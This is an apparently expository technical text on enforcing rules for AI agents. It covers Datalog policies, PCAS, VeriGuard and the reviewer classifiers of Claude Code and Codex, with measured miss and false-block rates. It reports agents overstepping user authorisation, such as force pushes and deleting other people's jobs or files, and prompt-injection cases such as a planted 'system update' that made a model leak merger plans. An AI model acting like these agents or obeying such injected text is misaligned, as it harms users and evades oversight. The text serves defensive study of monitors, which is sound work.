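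Holding back an action works badly when the agent needs its result. If the message should contain a payment reference, the agent can't write the message until the refund has gone through. Insertion is then the better choice. The enforcement point pays the refund at once and sends a standard message if the agent hasn't written one after ten minutes. The shop then has to stop the agent from sending a second message a moment later.

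Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, points out that edit automata leave much of the work to the person who writes the rule. The shop only has to state what it wants in LTL, but with an edit automaton it also has to specify when to suppress an action and what to insert. Cassar therefore derives the enforcing machine automatically from a logical formula. His method covers a class of safety properties and enforces them only by suppressing actions.

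Cassar also proves two guarantees that earlier researchers had proposed for such machines. An enforcer is *sound* if every run it outputs satisfies the rule. It is *transparent* if it leaves runs that already satisfy the rule essentially unchanged. A gate that denies every refund is sound for R3 but not transparent. Measured against the formula, soundness corresponds roughly to a miss rate of zero and transparency to a false-block rate of zero.

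### Events that no gate can block

Schneider showed that every enforceable rule is a safety property. Some safety properties still can't be enforced, often because someone or something other than the agent takes the harmful step.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle paid by card. After receiving the $80 refund, the customer asks the bank for a *chargeback*, a forced reversal of the original payment, and gets another $80. The shop wants a rule that it repays each order at most once, whether by refund or by chargeback. This is a safety property, because the second repayment is visible at a definite point. But the shop's gate can't stop the chargeback, because the bank carries it out.

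Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of this problem in the 1980s, known as *supervisory control theory*. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can only observe. Let $L$ be the set of finite traces that could occur without a supervisor, let $K$ be the set of those that the rule permits, and let $\Sigma_u$ be the set of uncontrollable events. If every beginning of a permitted trace is also permitted, the rule is *controllable* when

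$$\tau \in K,\; u \in \Sigma_u,\; \tau u \in L \;\Longrightarrow\; \tau u \in K.$$

In other words, no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted trace into a forbidden one. The rule about repayments fails this condition because a trace with one refund is permitted, but a chargeback can follow and make it forbidden.

When a rule isn't controllable, the supervisor has to intervene earlier. Ramadge and Wonham showed that every such rule contains a largest controllable part, which prevents violations while forbidding as little as possible. In the shop, the gate would deny a refund whenever a chargeback is still possible. It could allow refunds to customers who paid with a gift card or whose time to dispute the payment has run out.

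The shop probably wouldn't want this solution. Refusing refunds to everyone who paid by card would encourage the chargebacks that the rule is supposed to prevent. A weaker rule, that the agent must not pay a refund after a chargeback, is controllable, because the agent takes the last step in any violation. The shop can then contest duplicate chargebacks, using the refund as evidence. The theory doesn't determine which rule is better, but it shows before anything goes wrong that the original one requires either refusing refunds to card customers or remedying violations afterwards.

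Basin et al. (2012) similarly refine Schneider's theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe. This distinction is particularly useful for rules about time. R4 with a ten-minute deadline is a safety property, and any violation occurs when the tenth minute ends. A gate can't stop time from passing, so one that can only deny actions can't enforce the deadline, but one that can insert a message in the ninth minute can.

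A deadline is easier to enforce when it is tied to an event the gate can block. The shop could require the agent to send the message before closing the conversation. The gate then denies any attempt to close the conversation until the agent has sent the message. This works only if the agent can't end the conversation another way and the customer's departure doesn't count as closing it.

### Leaving a way to finish

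A gate can enforce every rule and still leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Supervisory control theory therefore also requires the supervised system to be *non-blocking*. The designer marks some traces as complete, such as those in which the customer's request has been answered and the agent has no required message left to send. The system is non-blocking if every trace it can reach has a permitted continuation that is complete.

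Suppose the shop forbids the agent to close a conversation while the customer has an unanswered refund request, and counts only a refund as an answer. A customer who has lost access to the account can't pass the identity check, so R1 rules out the refund and the new rule prevents the agent from closing the conversation. The agent can still look up the order and send messages, but it can't finish. LTL3 reports no violation, because a run in which the agent waits forever breaks neither rule. Checking the non-blocking requirement reveals the mistake, and the shop can fix it by also counting a transfer to an employee as an answer.

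The non-blocking requirement is fairly weak, since a way to finish only has to exist. If a large refund needs an employee's approval, the system is non-blocking as long as an employee could approve it, even if the office is closed for a week. An agent may also fail to find the permitted way to finish.

### Hidden and reordered events

All these verdicts depend on the verifier observing every relevant event. Ferrando and Malvone point out that standard monitors treat a missing observation as a negative one. In their test case, a simulated rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to return to base for decontamination unless it has detected gamma radiation. In a sample trace, the rover returns to base and the record for that moment contains no gamma reading, so the standard monitor reports a violation. But if the sensor failed, the missing reading isn't evidence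 that there was no radiation, and the rover may have behaved correctly. Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false", so that a record with neither means the fact is unknown.

Bollig defines verdicts for an observer who may see only part of what the system does. The verdict is true if every run that could have produced the sequence of observations so far satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. An inconclusive verdict can therefore reflect uncertainty about the past as well as the future. Ordinary LTL3 is the special case in which the observer sees everything and the system could do anything next.

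Suppose that an employee at the shop sometimes repays a customer by bank transfer, outside the payment ledger. Whether the verifier can detect the transfer depends on the traces it leaves. Bollig's examples include a hidden error that produces a visible signal two steps later, one that produces a signal after a delay with no upper limit, and one that produces no signal. An observer can eventually detect the first two errors but never the third. If the accounts department enters each transfer in the ledger the next morning, the verifier will detect it then, which is soon enough for an audit but too late for a refund that the agent proposes on the afternoon of the transfer.

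A gate must give the same verdict on any two traces it cannot distinguish. Suppose that 100 customers' agents make refund requests that look routine, but employees have already repaid 2 of those customers through transfers missing from the trace. Allowing all 100 requests lets through 2 duplicate refunds, while denying them all blocks 98 acceptable ones. Rewriting the formula for R3 cannot separate the two groups. The shop has to give the verifier more information by requiring employees to record transfers at once, or delay the refunds until the next morning's entries arrive.

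Events can also reach the verifier in the wrong order, which can make a final verdict wrong. If the login service reports more slowly than the payment service, a trace may show the refund before the identity check even though the check happened first, and R1 becomes permanently false. To prevent this for R1, the shop needs timestamps it can trust or, more simply, an enforcement point that holds the refund until the login service's report arrives.

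The order of some events shouldn't matter, such as when one subagent looks up order 5512 and another looks up a different order. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes a monitor that gives the same verdict for every ordering of independent actions. The designer declares which actions are independent, and the logic then can't express a rule that depends on their order. But the monitor's size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the formula nests more "until" operators. Combining hidden events with exact clock times is harder still, and Bollig shows that some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

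## Checking with fixed rules and proofs

A program can evaluate rules such as R1 to R3 directly. Such a verifier is *deterministic*, meaning it always returns the same verdict for the same action and facts. It doesn't use a language model to decide, so a customer's persuasive wording doesn't affect the verdict unless it changes the facts.

### R1 to R3 as a program

*Datalog* is a small programming language for rules. Each rule has a head and a body, separated by `:-`, and the head holds if everything in the body holds. The program starts from a list of facts, derives everything that follows from them and stops. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts, which matters because the agent's action is waiting. The shop could write its first three rules, all of them safety properties, like this:

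```
AmountOK(a)   :- Refund(a, order, amount), amount <= 200.
AmountOK(a)   :- Refund(a, order, amount), Approved(a, person), MayApprove(person).
Allowed(a)    :- Refund(a, order, amount), Verified(order), AmountOK(a).
Denied(a)     :- Refund(a, order, amount), Paid(order).
Authorized(a) :- Allowed(a), not Denied(a).
```

`Refund` comes from the proposed action, `Verified` from the login service, `Approved` from the shop's approval records and `Paid` from the payment ledger. The two rules for `AmountOK` are alternatives, so R2 holds if the body of either rule holds.

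Suppose a customer asks for $250, claims that a manager has already agreed, and repeats the request four times, growing angrier. No message can create an `Approved` fact, so the program cannot derive `AmountOK`, and the fifth request gets the same verdict as the first. These rules produce only allow or deny, so when they deny a request because an approval is missing, the enforcement point has to change the verdict to ask.

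Rules that use `not` need care because Datalog treats any missing fact as false. A missing `Verified(5512)` makes R1 fail closed, but a missing `Paid(5512)` makes R3 fail open, as an empty ledger lookup can in XACML. The shop can fix this in Datalog by adding a fact such as `LedgerRead(order)` to the body of `Allowed`.

Let $P$ be the rules and $F_a$ the facts that the verifier holds when it judges action $a$. For every action that passes through the gate and runs, a correct implementation guarantees that

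$$P(a, F_a) = \text{allow}.$$

The shop wants a stronger guarantee that it never pays a refund that violates its policy. This follows only if $P$ expresses the policy correctly, $F_a$ matches the world, and no refund reaches the payment service by another route. The verifier can't establish any of these conditions itself.

### Valid shell commands

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well a deterministic check that takes little compute catches faulty shell commands before they run. The test set contains 9,930 commands for 482 tools on one Linux machine. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from a collection of examples that people compiled. Althoubi altered commands to produce four groups of 1,986 invalid ones: commands with a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, an invented long option such as `--fast`, or an invented short option such as `-q`.

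The verifier uses the shell to parse the command without running it, looks up the program on the machine, and compares each option, or *flag*, with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract a list, it abstains on the flags.

| Configuration | Invalid commands caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All tests, abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |
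| All tests, but checking only long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax and program tests only | 50.0% | 0% |

All 198 false blocks in the full configuration came from real flags that the extraction had missed. For example, `grep` accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, but a list taken from the help text may lack the British spelling. The ambiguous flags have a single dash followed by several letters, as in `tar -xzf`, so they may be one flag or several. Abstaining on these flags removed 59 of the 198 false blocks.

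Abstaining caused no extra misses, but only because none of the invented flags in the test had that form. If an agent invented one that did, the verifier would let it through. The 50% in the last row also depends on the make-up of the test set, since two of its four equal groups contain exactly the errors that the syntax and program tests look for. Althoubi used those same two tests to confirm that the commands in these groups were invalid, so the verifier was certain to catch them all. The results for flags are more informative. The verifier caught 91.6% of the invented flags, and it probably missed most of the others because it couldn't extract the tools' flags.

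Althoubi also ran the verifier on 42 commands from a Claude model, but all were valid, so its performance on a real agent's mistakes is unknown. Even the syntax and program tests can block good commands, because the program lookup misses shortcuts that a user has defined in the shell, and the parser rejects unfinished fragments. Althoubi recommends abstaining in those cases, blocking on other syntax and program errors, and treating a suspicious flag only as a warning. The check takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds once the tool's flags are stored, but extracting them can take almost three seconds the first time.

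### Edits that land in the wrong place

A command with an invented flag usually produces an error message that the agent can read and act on, but a code edit can change the wrong lines and still report success. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote each edit in several formats, and then altered the files slightly, as another person or process might after the agent reads a file but before it makes the edit.

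Edits that identified their target by line number ("replace lines 40 to 52") never succeeded after a single line had been inserted or deleted earlier in the file, and they silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases, even when the file hadn't changed, because two functions had the same name. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced never failed silently, provided the software rejected the edit when the quotation matched more than one place. When the software applied the edit to the first match instead, about 2% failed silently.

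Looser matching allows many edits that would otherwise fail, but it also introduces mistakes. Althoubi's remedy accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted code and clearly better than the second-best match. This produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the loosest matching. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile because the agent can reread the file and try again after a refusal.

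The result also shows how tool design can help a verifier catch mistakes. If the shop's agent could request a refund for "the second order in the list", a new order might change which purchase that phrase refers to. A request that names order 5512, the kettle and the $80 price gives the verifier enough detail to detect a mismatch.

Both experiments test whether an action is valid but not whether anyone wants it. A correctly spelled command that deletes the wrong branch passes every test, and so does an edit that inserts a bug exactly where the agent intended. Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to deceive the check.

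### PCAS and the graph of causes

Rules about influence need more than a list of events in order of time. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, describe PCAS, which takes an existing agent and a set of rules in a language derived from Datalog, and adds a gate that applies the rules to each action. PCAS records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an edge from each event to those that depend on it. Two rules then find everything that event `x` depends on:

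```
Depends(x, y) :- Edge(y, x).
Depends(x, y) :- Depends(x, z), Edge(y, z).
```

The second line refers to itself, so it applies to a chain of any length, including one through several agents. If a subagent reads a hostile web page and summarises it for the main agent, an email based on the summary still depends on the page.

The researchers tested this with an assistant that could read classified files and send email. One file contained a fake system update with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only safeguard was a written instruction against leaks, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. A rule that blocks outside email once the assistant has read both untrusted and sensitive material stopped the leak in all five, and the assistant still completed a legitimate email task each time. These results show that the rule can work, but five trials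 of one attack are too few to measure how reliably it does.

The graph records only that an event could have influenced an action. PCAS links a model's response to every message the model received. Every refund in the shop follows a customer's message, so a rule against refunds that depend on such messages would block every refund. To ensure that the account number came from the original payment record, the shop would do better to compare it directly with the number in that record.

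### Zero violations and a 93% pass rate

Palumbo and colleagues also tested PCAS on six tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Three models attempted each task five times with PCAS and five times without. The agents without PCAS had the company's policy in their prompts, while those with PCAS had no written policy but received an explanation whenever the gate denied an action.

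The paper reports that compliance rose from 48% to 93% with PCAS and that no run with PCAS violated the policy. The percentages are pass rates, and a run passes only if the agent completes the task correctly, so a run can fail without violating the policy. The agents passed 43 of 90 runs without PCAS and 84 of 90 with it. All six remaining failures involved GPT-5.2. On a booking task it chose the wrong payment method or left out a passenger, and on a returns task it sent back some items too early or used the wrong identifiers. None of these actions broke a rule in the PCAS policy, so enforcing the policy could not prevent them.

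Whether an error counts as a violation therefore depends on which rules someone has written. Using the wrong payment method was a violation in the retail tasks, where a rule covered it, but a reasoning error in the airline booking.

The improvement is most convincing on the two cancellation tasks, in which customers had no valid grounds for cancelling but rephrased their reason or kept insisting. The agents passed 2 of 30 runs without PCAS and all 30 with it. But the researchers chose all six tasks to provoke violations, so we can infer little about ordinary customers from the 48%. They also attribute the remaining failures to the model and say these occur equally often without PCAS. That is true of the returns task, but on the booking task GPT-5.2 passed four of five runs without PCAS and only two of five with it. There were too few runs to tell whether the gate contributed. With PCAS, runs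 took about 20% longer on average, mainly because agents had to retry after denials, but cost 3.3% less because the prompts were shorter.

In *VerAct*, Nguyen reports a similar gap between obeying the rules and completing the task. When models proposed actions and a symbolic program checked them, none of the 28,080 runs violated a constraint, but only 80.1% succeeded.

### Where the guarantee can fail

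PCAS enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. The cancellation rule printed in the paper denies every cancellation whose stated reason is an accidental booking. But in a later version of the work, which calls the system FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues explain that such a customer may still cancel if the ticket is in business class, the booking is less than 24 hours old or the airline has cancelled the flight. PCAS had no false blocks on the six tasks, so the problem didn't show up in the test.

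The FORGE rules contain a gap in the other direction. They require the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and for any reservation. Under this rule, a customer's "yes" to a new booking also counts as confirmation to cancel an old one. Tying the confirmation to one exact request would close the gap.

The facts can also be incomplete. If part of the agent's software runs several tasks at once and sends messages that FORGE doesn't record in time, the verifier may check an action against a graph that lacks the relevant event. As for routing, FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. Requests made through another library would go unchecked until someone added support for it.

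Some rules are awkward to write even when the facts are available. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so the shop's $2,000 daily limit needs extra rules that compare timestamps and select today's refunds before adding them up.

### VeriGuard's proofs

A test covers the cases that its author thought of, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use proofs to check the verifier's own code before the agent starts work. The process has four steps:

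1. A language model turns a written policy into a Python function that will allow or deny actions. It also writes a list of constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it adopts the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
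4. Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

The proof has the form

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds before the function $p$ runs, $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. For R2, $C_{\text{post}}$ could state that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is at most $200 or a person has approved the refund. If the model has typed 2,000 instead of 200 in the function, the proof fails, since a $250 refund without approval is a counterexample. If the model has misread the policy and put 2,000 in both the function and the constraint, the proof succeeds. The mistake is the same kind as RefineAct's mistranslated balance condition, but now it comes with a proof. Miculicich and colleagues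 acknowledge that the user has to check the constraints by hand.

The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. Before each action, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the values that the function needs. If it reads an $800 refund as $80, the proved function correctly allows an $80 refund, but the shop pays $800. The shop can avoid this error by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

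Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks that includes hostile instructions and false entries in an agent's memory. They compared it with a guardrail in which a language model judges directly whether an action complies with the policy.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, model guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
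| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both defences reduced successful attacks to 0% with every model, so VeriGuard's only advantage was that the agent could still complete more tasks. Some of that advantage may come from what the system does after it denies an action. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of tasks when the system blocked the whole action. Asking the agent to make a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could proceed anyway. When the system asked for a new plan and also blocked the offending tool call, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

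The experiment doesn't show that the proof prevented any attacks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate fell from 53.5% to about 10% once the model had written the function, and reached 0% before they added the proof. The proof may still catch errors on inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

VeriGuard also made no errors on a test of access to hospital records. On a test of web agents with rules about what each user may do, it missed at most 1% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its denials were wrong. Hand-written rules from an earlier study missed 42% of the forbidden actions on that test, so fixed rules can perform badly when the people writing them don't anticipate enough cases.

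### Conditions that need a reader

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may refund an item only if it arrived damaged. This is easy to write in Datalog by adding `Damaged(order)` to the body of `Allowed`, but no database contains that fact. The evidence is a customer's message, perhaps "the lid was loose and then I dropped it", and R1 to R3 cannot express whether that counts as arriving damaged. A person or program has to read the message and answer yes or no.

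FORGE lets a rule call a language model for this purpose. In one example, a manager asks a personal assistant when a colleague is free. The assistant's first answer mentions doctor's appointments, and a rule denies it because a model finds that the text gives reasons for the colleague's absence. The second answer gives only the free and busy times, so it passes. Palumbo and colleagues warn that if the model overlooks a cleverly worded reason, the answer will reveal private information. Although the rule is fixed, it relies on a model's judgement, so the model's errors can lead the verifier to the wrong verdict.

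Such a call is best used only for the part that requires reading. Nguyen found that having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because the models got confused about time and made arithmetic mistakes. A program handles time and arithmetic easily, so the shop can check the order of events and the amounts with its five lines of Datalog and use a model only to judge whether the kettle arrived damaged.

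## Checking with a second AI model

A reviewer model can read the customer's message and judge within seconds whether the kettle arrived damaged. It can also catch actions that no rule covers. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to send a customer another buyer's home address so the two can swap parcels. R1 to R4 don't mention addresses, but a reviewer model with a general instruction to stop disclosures of personal data would probably block the message.

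In return, the shop gives up the certainty of a fixed rule. A model's verdict can change with the wording of the conversation, and nobody can list the inputs on which it will fail. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's Auto-review as trading determinism for expressivity. Their red-teaming, in which people and models tried to defeat the reviewer, found commands that it wrongly approved. They are fixing these cases but don't expect such a system to provide deterministic guarantees. The evidence for a reviewer model therefore consists of error rates, which depend heavily on what the model reads and which actions it judges.

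### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

Claude Code's classifier checks an action in up to two stages. In the fast stage, the model reads the transcript and outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the second stage rarely runs. When it does, it can reuse most of the computation from the fast stage, because only the final instruction has changed.

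Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

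An action is *overeager* when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it.

The reasoning stage receives only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can release an action but can't stop one that the fast stage allowed. Let $m_1$ and $f_1$ be the miss rate and false-block rate of the fast stage. Let $m_2$ be the share of flagged bad actions that the reasoning stage releases, and $f_2$ the share of flagged acceptable actions that it still blocks. The rates for both stages together are

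$$\text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = f_1 f_2.$$

Anthropic's figures imply that the reasoning stage released roughly 95% of the acceptable actions that the fast stage had flagged ($f_2 \approx 5\%$), along with about 11% of the overeager ones ($m_2 \approx 11\%$). On the set of 52, it therefore let through about five additional dangerous actions.

Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the fast stage alone would interrupt too much work. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions on average, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

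### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's other text and the results of its tool calls. One reason is to make the classifier judge the action itself, because an agent can write persuasive justifications for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier.

Hostile instructions usually enter a conversation through tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier isn't given the file, so the file's instructions can't influence it. The agent is trying to send passwords to a site the user never mentioned, which is enough reason for the classifier to block the action. The agent does read the file, so a separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning when one looks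 like an attack.

Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that received the agent's prose and the tool results. It did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and contained more of the agent's own framing.

The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the shop, a reviewer with the same restriction would see the customer's complaint and the proposed $80 refund but not the order lookup, so it couldn't confirm the price of the kettle. The shop's own software can add the price from the order database to what the reviewer sees.

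According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer also receives relevant tool results and the progress messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The tool results let it check whether a job number appeared in a list, but they can also expose it to text from a hostile web page. Anthropic's test supports leaving out the tool results and messages, though it covered only Anthropic's own classifier.

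### Consent to a different action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, not whether the action was dangerous. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent proposes a force push. The request is related to the action but doesn't mention overwriting the branch's history. In terms of the earlier condition $P(a) \subseteq U$, the classifier finds that the user has settled some of the consequential choices but doesn't check whether the user has settled all of them. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every fix it found made the results worse overall.

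The shop's reviewer could make the same mistake. Suppose an employee approves a $250 refund for one of a customer's orders in the morning, and in the afternoon the agent proposes a $250 refund for another of the customer's orders. A model that reads the conversation finds an approval with the right customer and amount, and may accept it for the second refund. The program for R2 compares the request's fingerprint with the approval records, finds no match and refers the refund to an employee. The shop should therefore have the program check approvals wherever it can record them with a fingerprint, and use the model only for consent expressed in ordinary language.

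Anthropic has since expanded the classifier's input. Besides the state of unsaved work, it now includes whether a push or pull request will go to a public, private or trusted repository. The surrounding software checks these facts, so they make up for some of the missing tool results without exposing the classifier to what the agent has read.

Anthropic made some of these changes after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld a separate set. On the withheld set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic,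 because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The 7% also doesn't replace the 17%, which came from cases where an agent overstepped in ordinary work.

### Auto-review's error rates

Trębacz and colleagues explain that Codex separates the reviewer from the main agent because OpenAI trains the agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. In April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intention in OpenAI's tests.

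In a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

In synthetic attacks that used hostile instructions, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses are disputes about the labels. The reviewer also caught 96.1% of the runs in the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test that counts a run as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it, even a harmless one.

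The two companies' main figures look easy to compare:

| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions stopped | 0.4% | About 0.9% at most |
| Actions in that test | Tool calls by Anthropic employees | Requests by OpenAI employees' agents to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% | 9.7% |
| Actions in that test | 52 real cases | Synthetic cases |

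These figures don't show which reviewer is better. Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without review, so its reviewer receives a different and probably harder mix of acceptable actions. The 0.9% may also include some correct denials, so it isn't strictly a false-block rate. OpenAI measured it on requests users had approved, and users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

The two companies' miss rates are even harder to compare, because neither company has tested the other's cases. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, possibly because synthetic cases are more blatant than real ones. This threefold difference within one classifier is larger than the gap between the two companies.

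Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions, running each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without approval checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The perfect result in auto mode therefore mostly reflects the Claude models' own resistance, since Claude Code's classifier had almost no successful attacks to block. Successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell by about 69% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

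### Requests with unclear limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests they wrote with a clear aim but unclear limits. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and they varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. Each simulated environment contained similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with a nearly identical name.

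The researchers fixed the list of authorised targets for each request in advance. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests, and another model, Claude Opus, compared each state-changing action with the list. A person who independently labelled 50 of the actions agreed with Opus on 44.

The agent attempted 253 such actions. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authorisation, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. The total combines actions that the classifier judged with file edits that it never received:

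| Route | Unsafe actions | Let through | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| Actions sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The unreviewed edits account for 44% of the misses. Even a perfect classifier would have left a miss rate of 36%, because the routing never sent it those edits. In most of these cases, the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, so it edited a project file that listed them.

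In the benchmark, that list stood in for the storage service, so removing an entry counted as deleting the file. In many real projects, editing a local list would delete nothing, but it could cause deletions where other software reads the list and acts on it, as some server management tools do. The 81.0% is accurate for this benchmark but depends on an unusual arrangement of files, so the 70.3% is better evidence about the classifier's own judgement.

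Ji and colleagues don't regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Their benchmark places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so in almost every case the classifier has to work out exactly what the user's consent covers. Anthropic had already identified this as the classifier's main weakness. The missing tool results make this weakness worse, because a list of jobs and their owners is often the only evidence of which job belongs to the user.

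The classifier blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when the stakes were higher. Between low-risk and high-risk settings, the miss rate for auto mode as a whole fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode also missed more unsafe actions when the request named one target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%). Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't verify each target. That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the mix of tasks differed between the two groups and the confidence intervals overlap, although the paper states that they don't.

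Auto mode had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed safely. The share rose from 29.7% without approval checks to 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. The study ran each task once and used the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic later changed.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Even if the classifier understands exactly what the user wants, it may not be able to tell from the text of a command what the command will do. For example, `make clean && make` follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. In one project it deletes temporary files and rebuilds the program, but in another it could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that also destroys a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same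 request and command but a harmless tool.

The CAPER system runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which connections it attempted. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects along with the conversation. CAPER keeps the result if the reviewer allows the command, and restores the container to its earlier state if the reviewer blocks it.

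| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer prevented much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Giving it predicted effects reduced the harm further but didn't help it recognise the safe twins. Giving it observed effects both reduced the harm further and helped it recognise the safe twins, so the reviewer needed better evidence more than stricter instructions.

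Harm was lowest, at 1.0% with no false blocks, when the reviewer received the command and the observed effects but not the conversation. This resembles Anthropic's finding that a shorter transcript works better. The result may not apply widely, because nobody in these tasks asks to delete the protected file, so the reviewer can do well without knowing the user's intent. It would need the conversation to recognise a deletion the user had requested.

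Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the dangerous tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result is evidence about judging commands from their text, but it doesn't show how Anthropic's own combination of models would perform.

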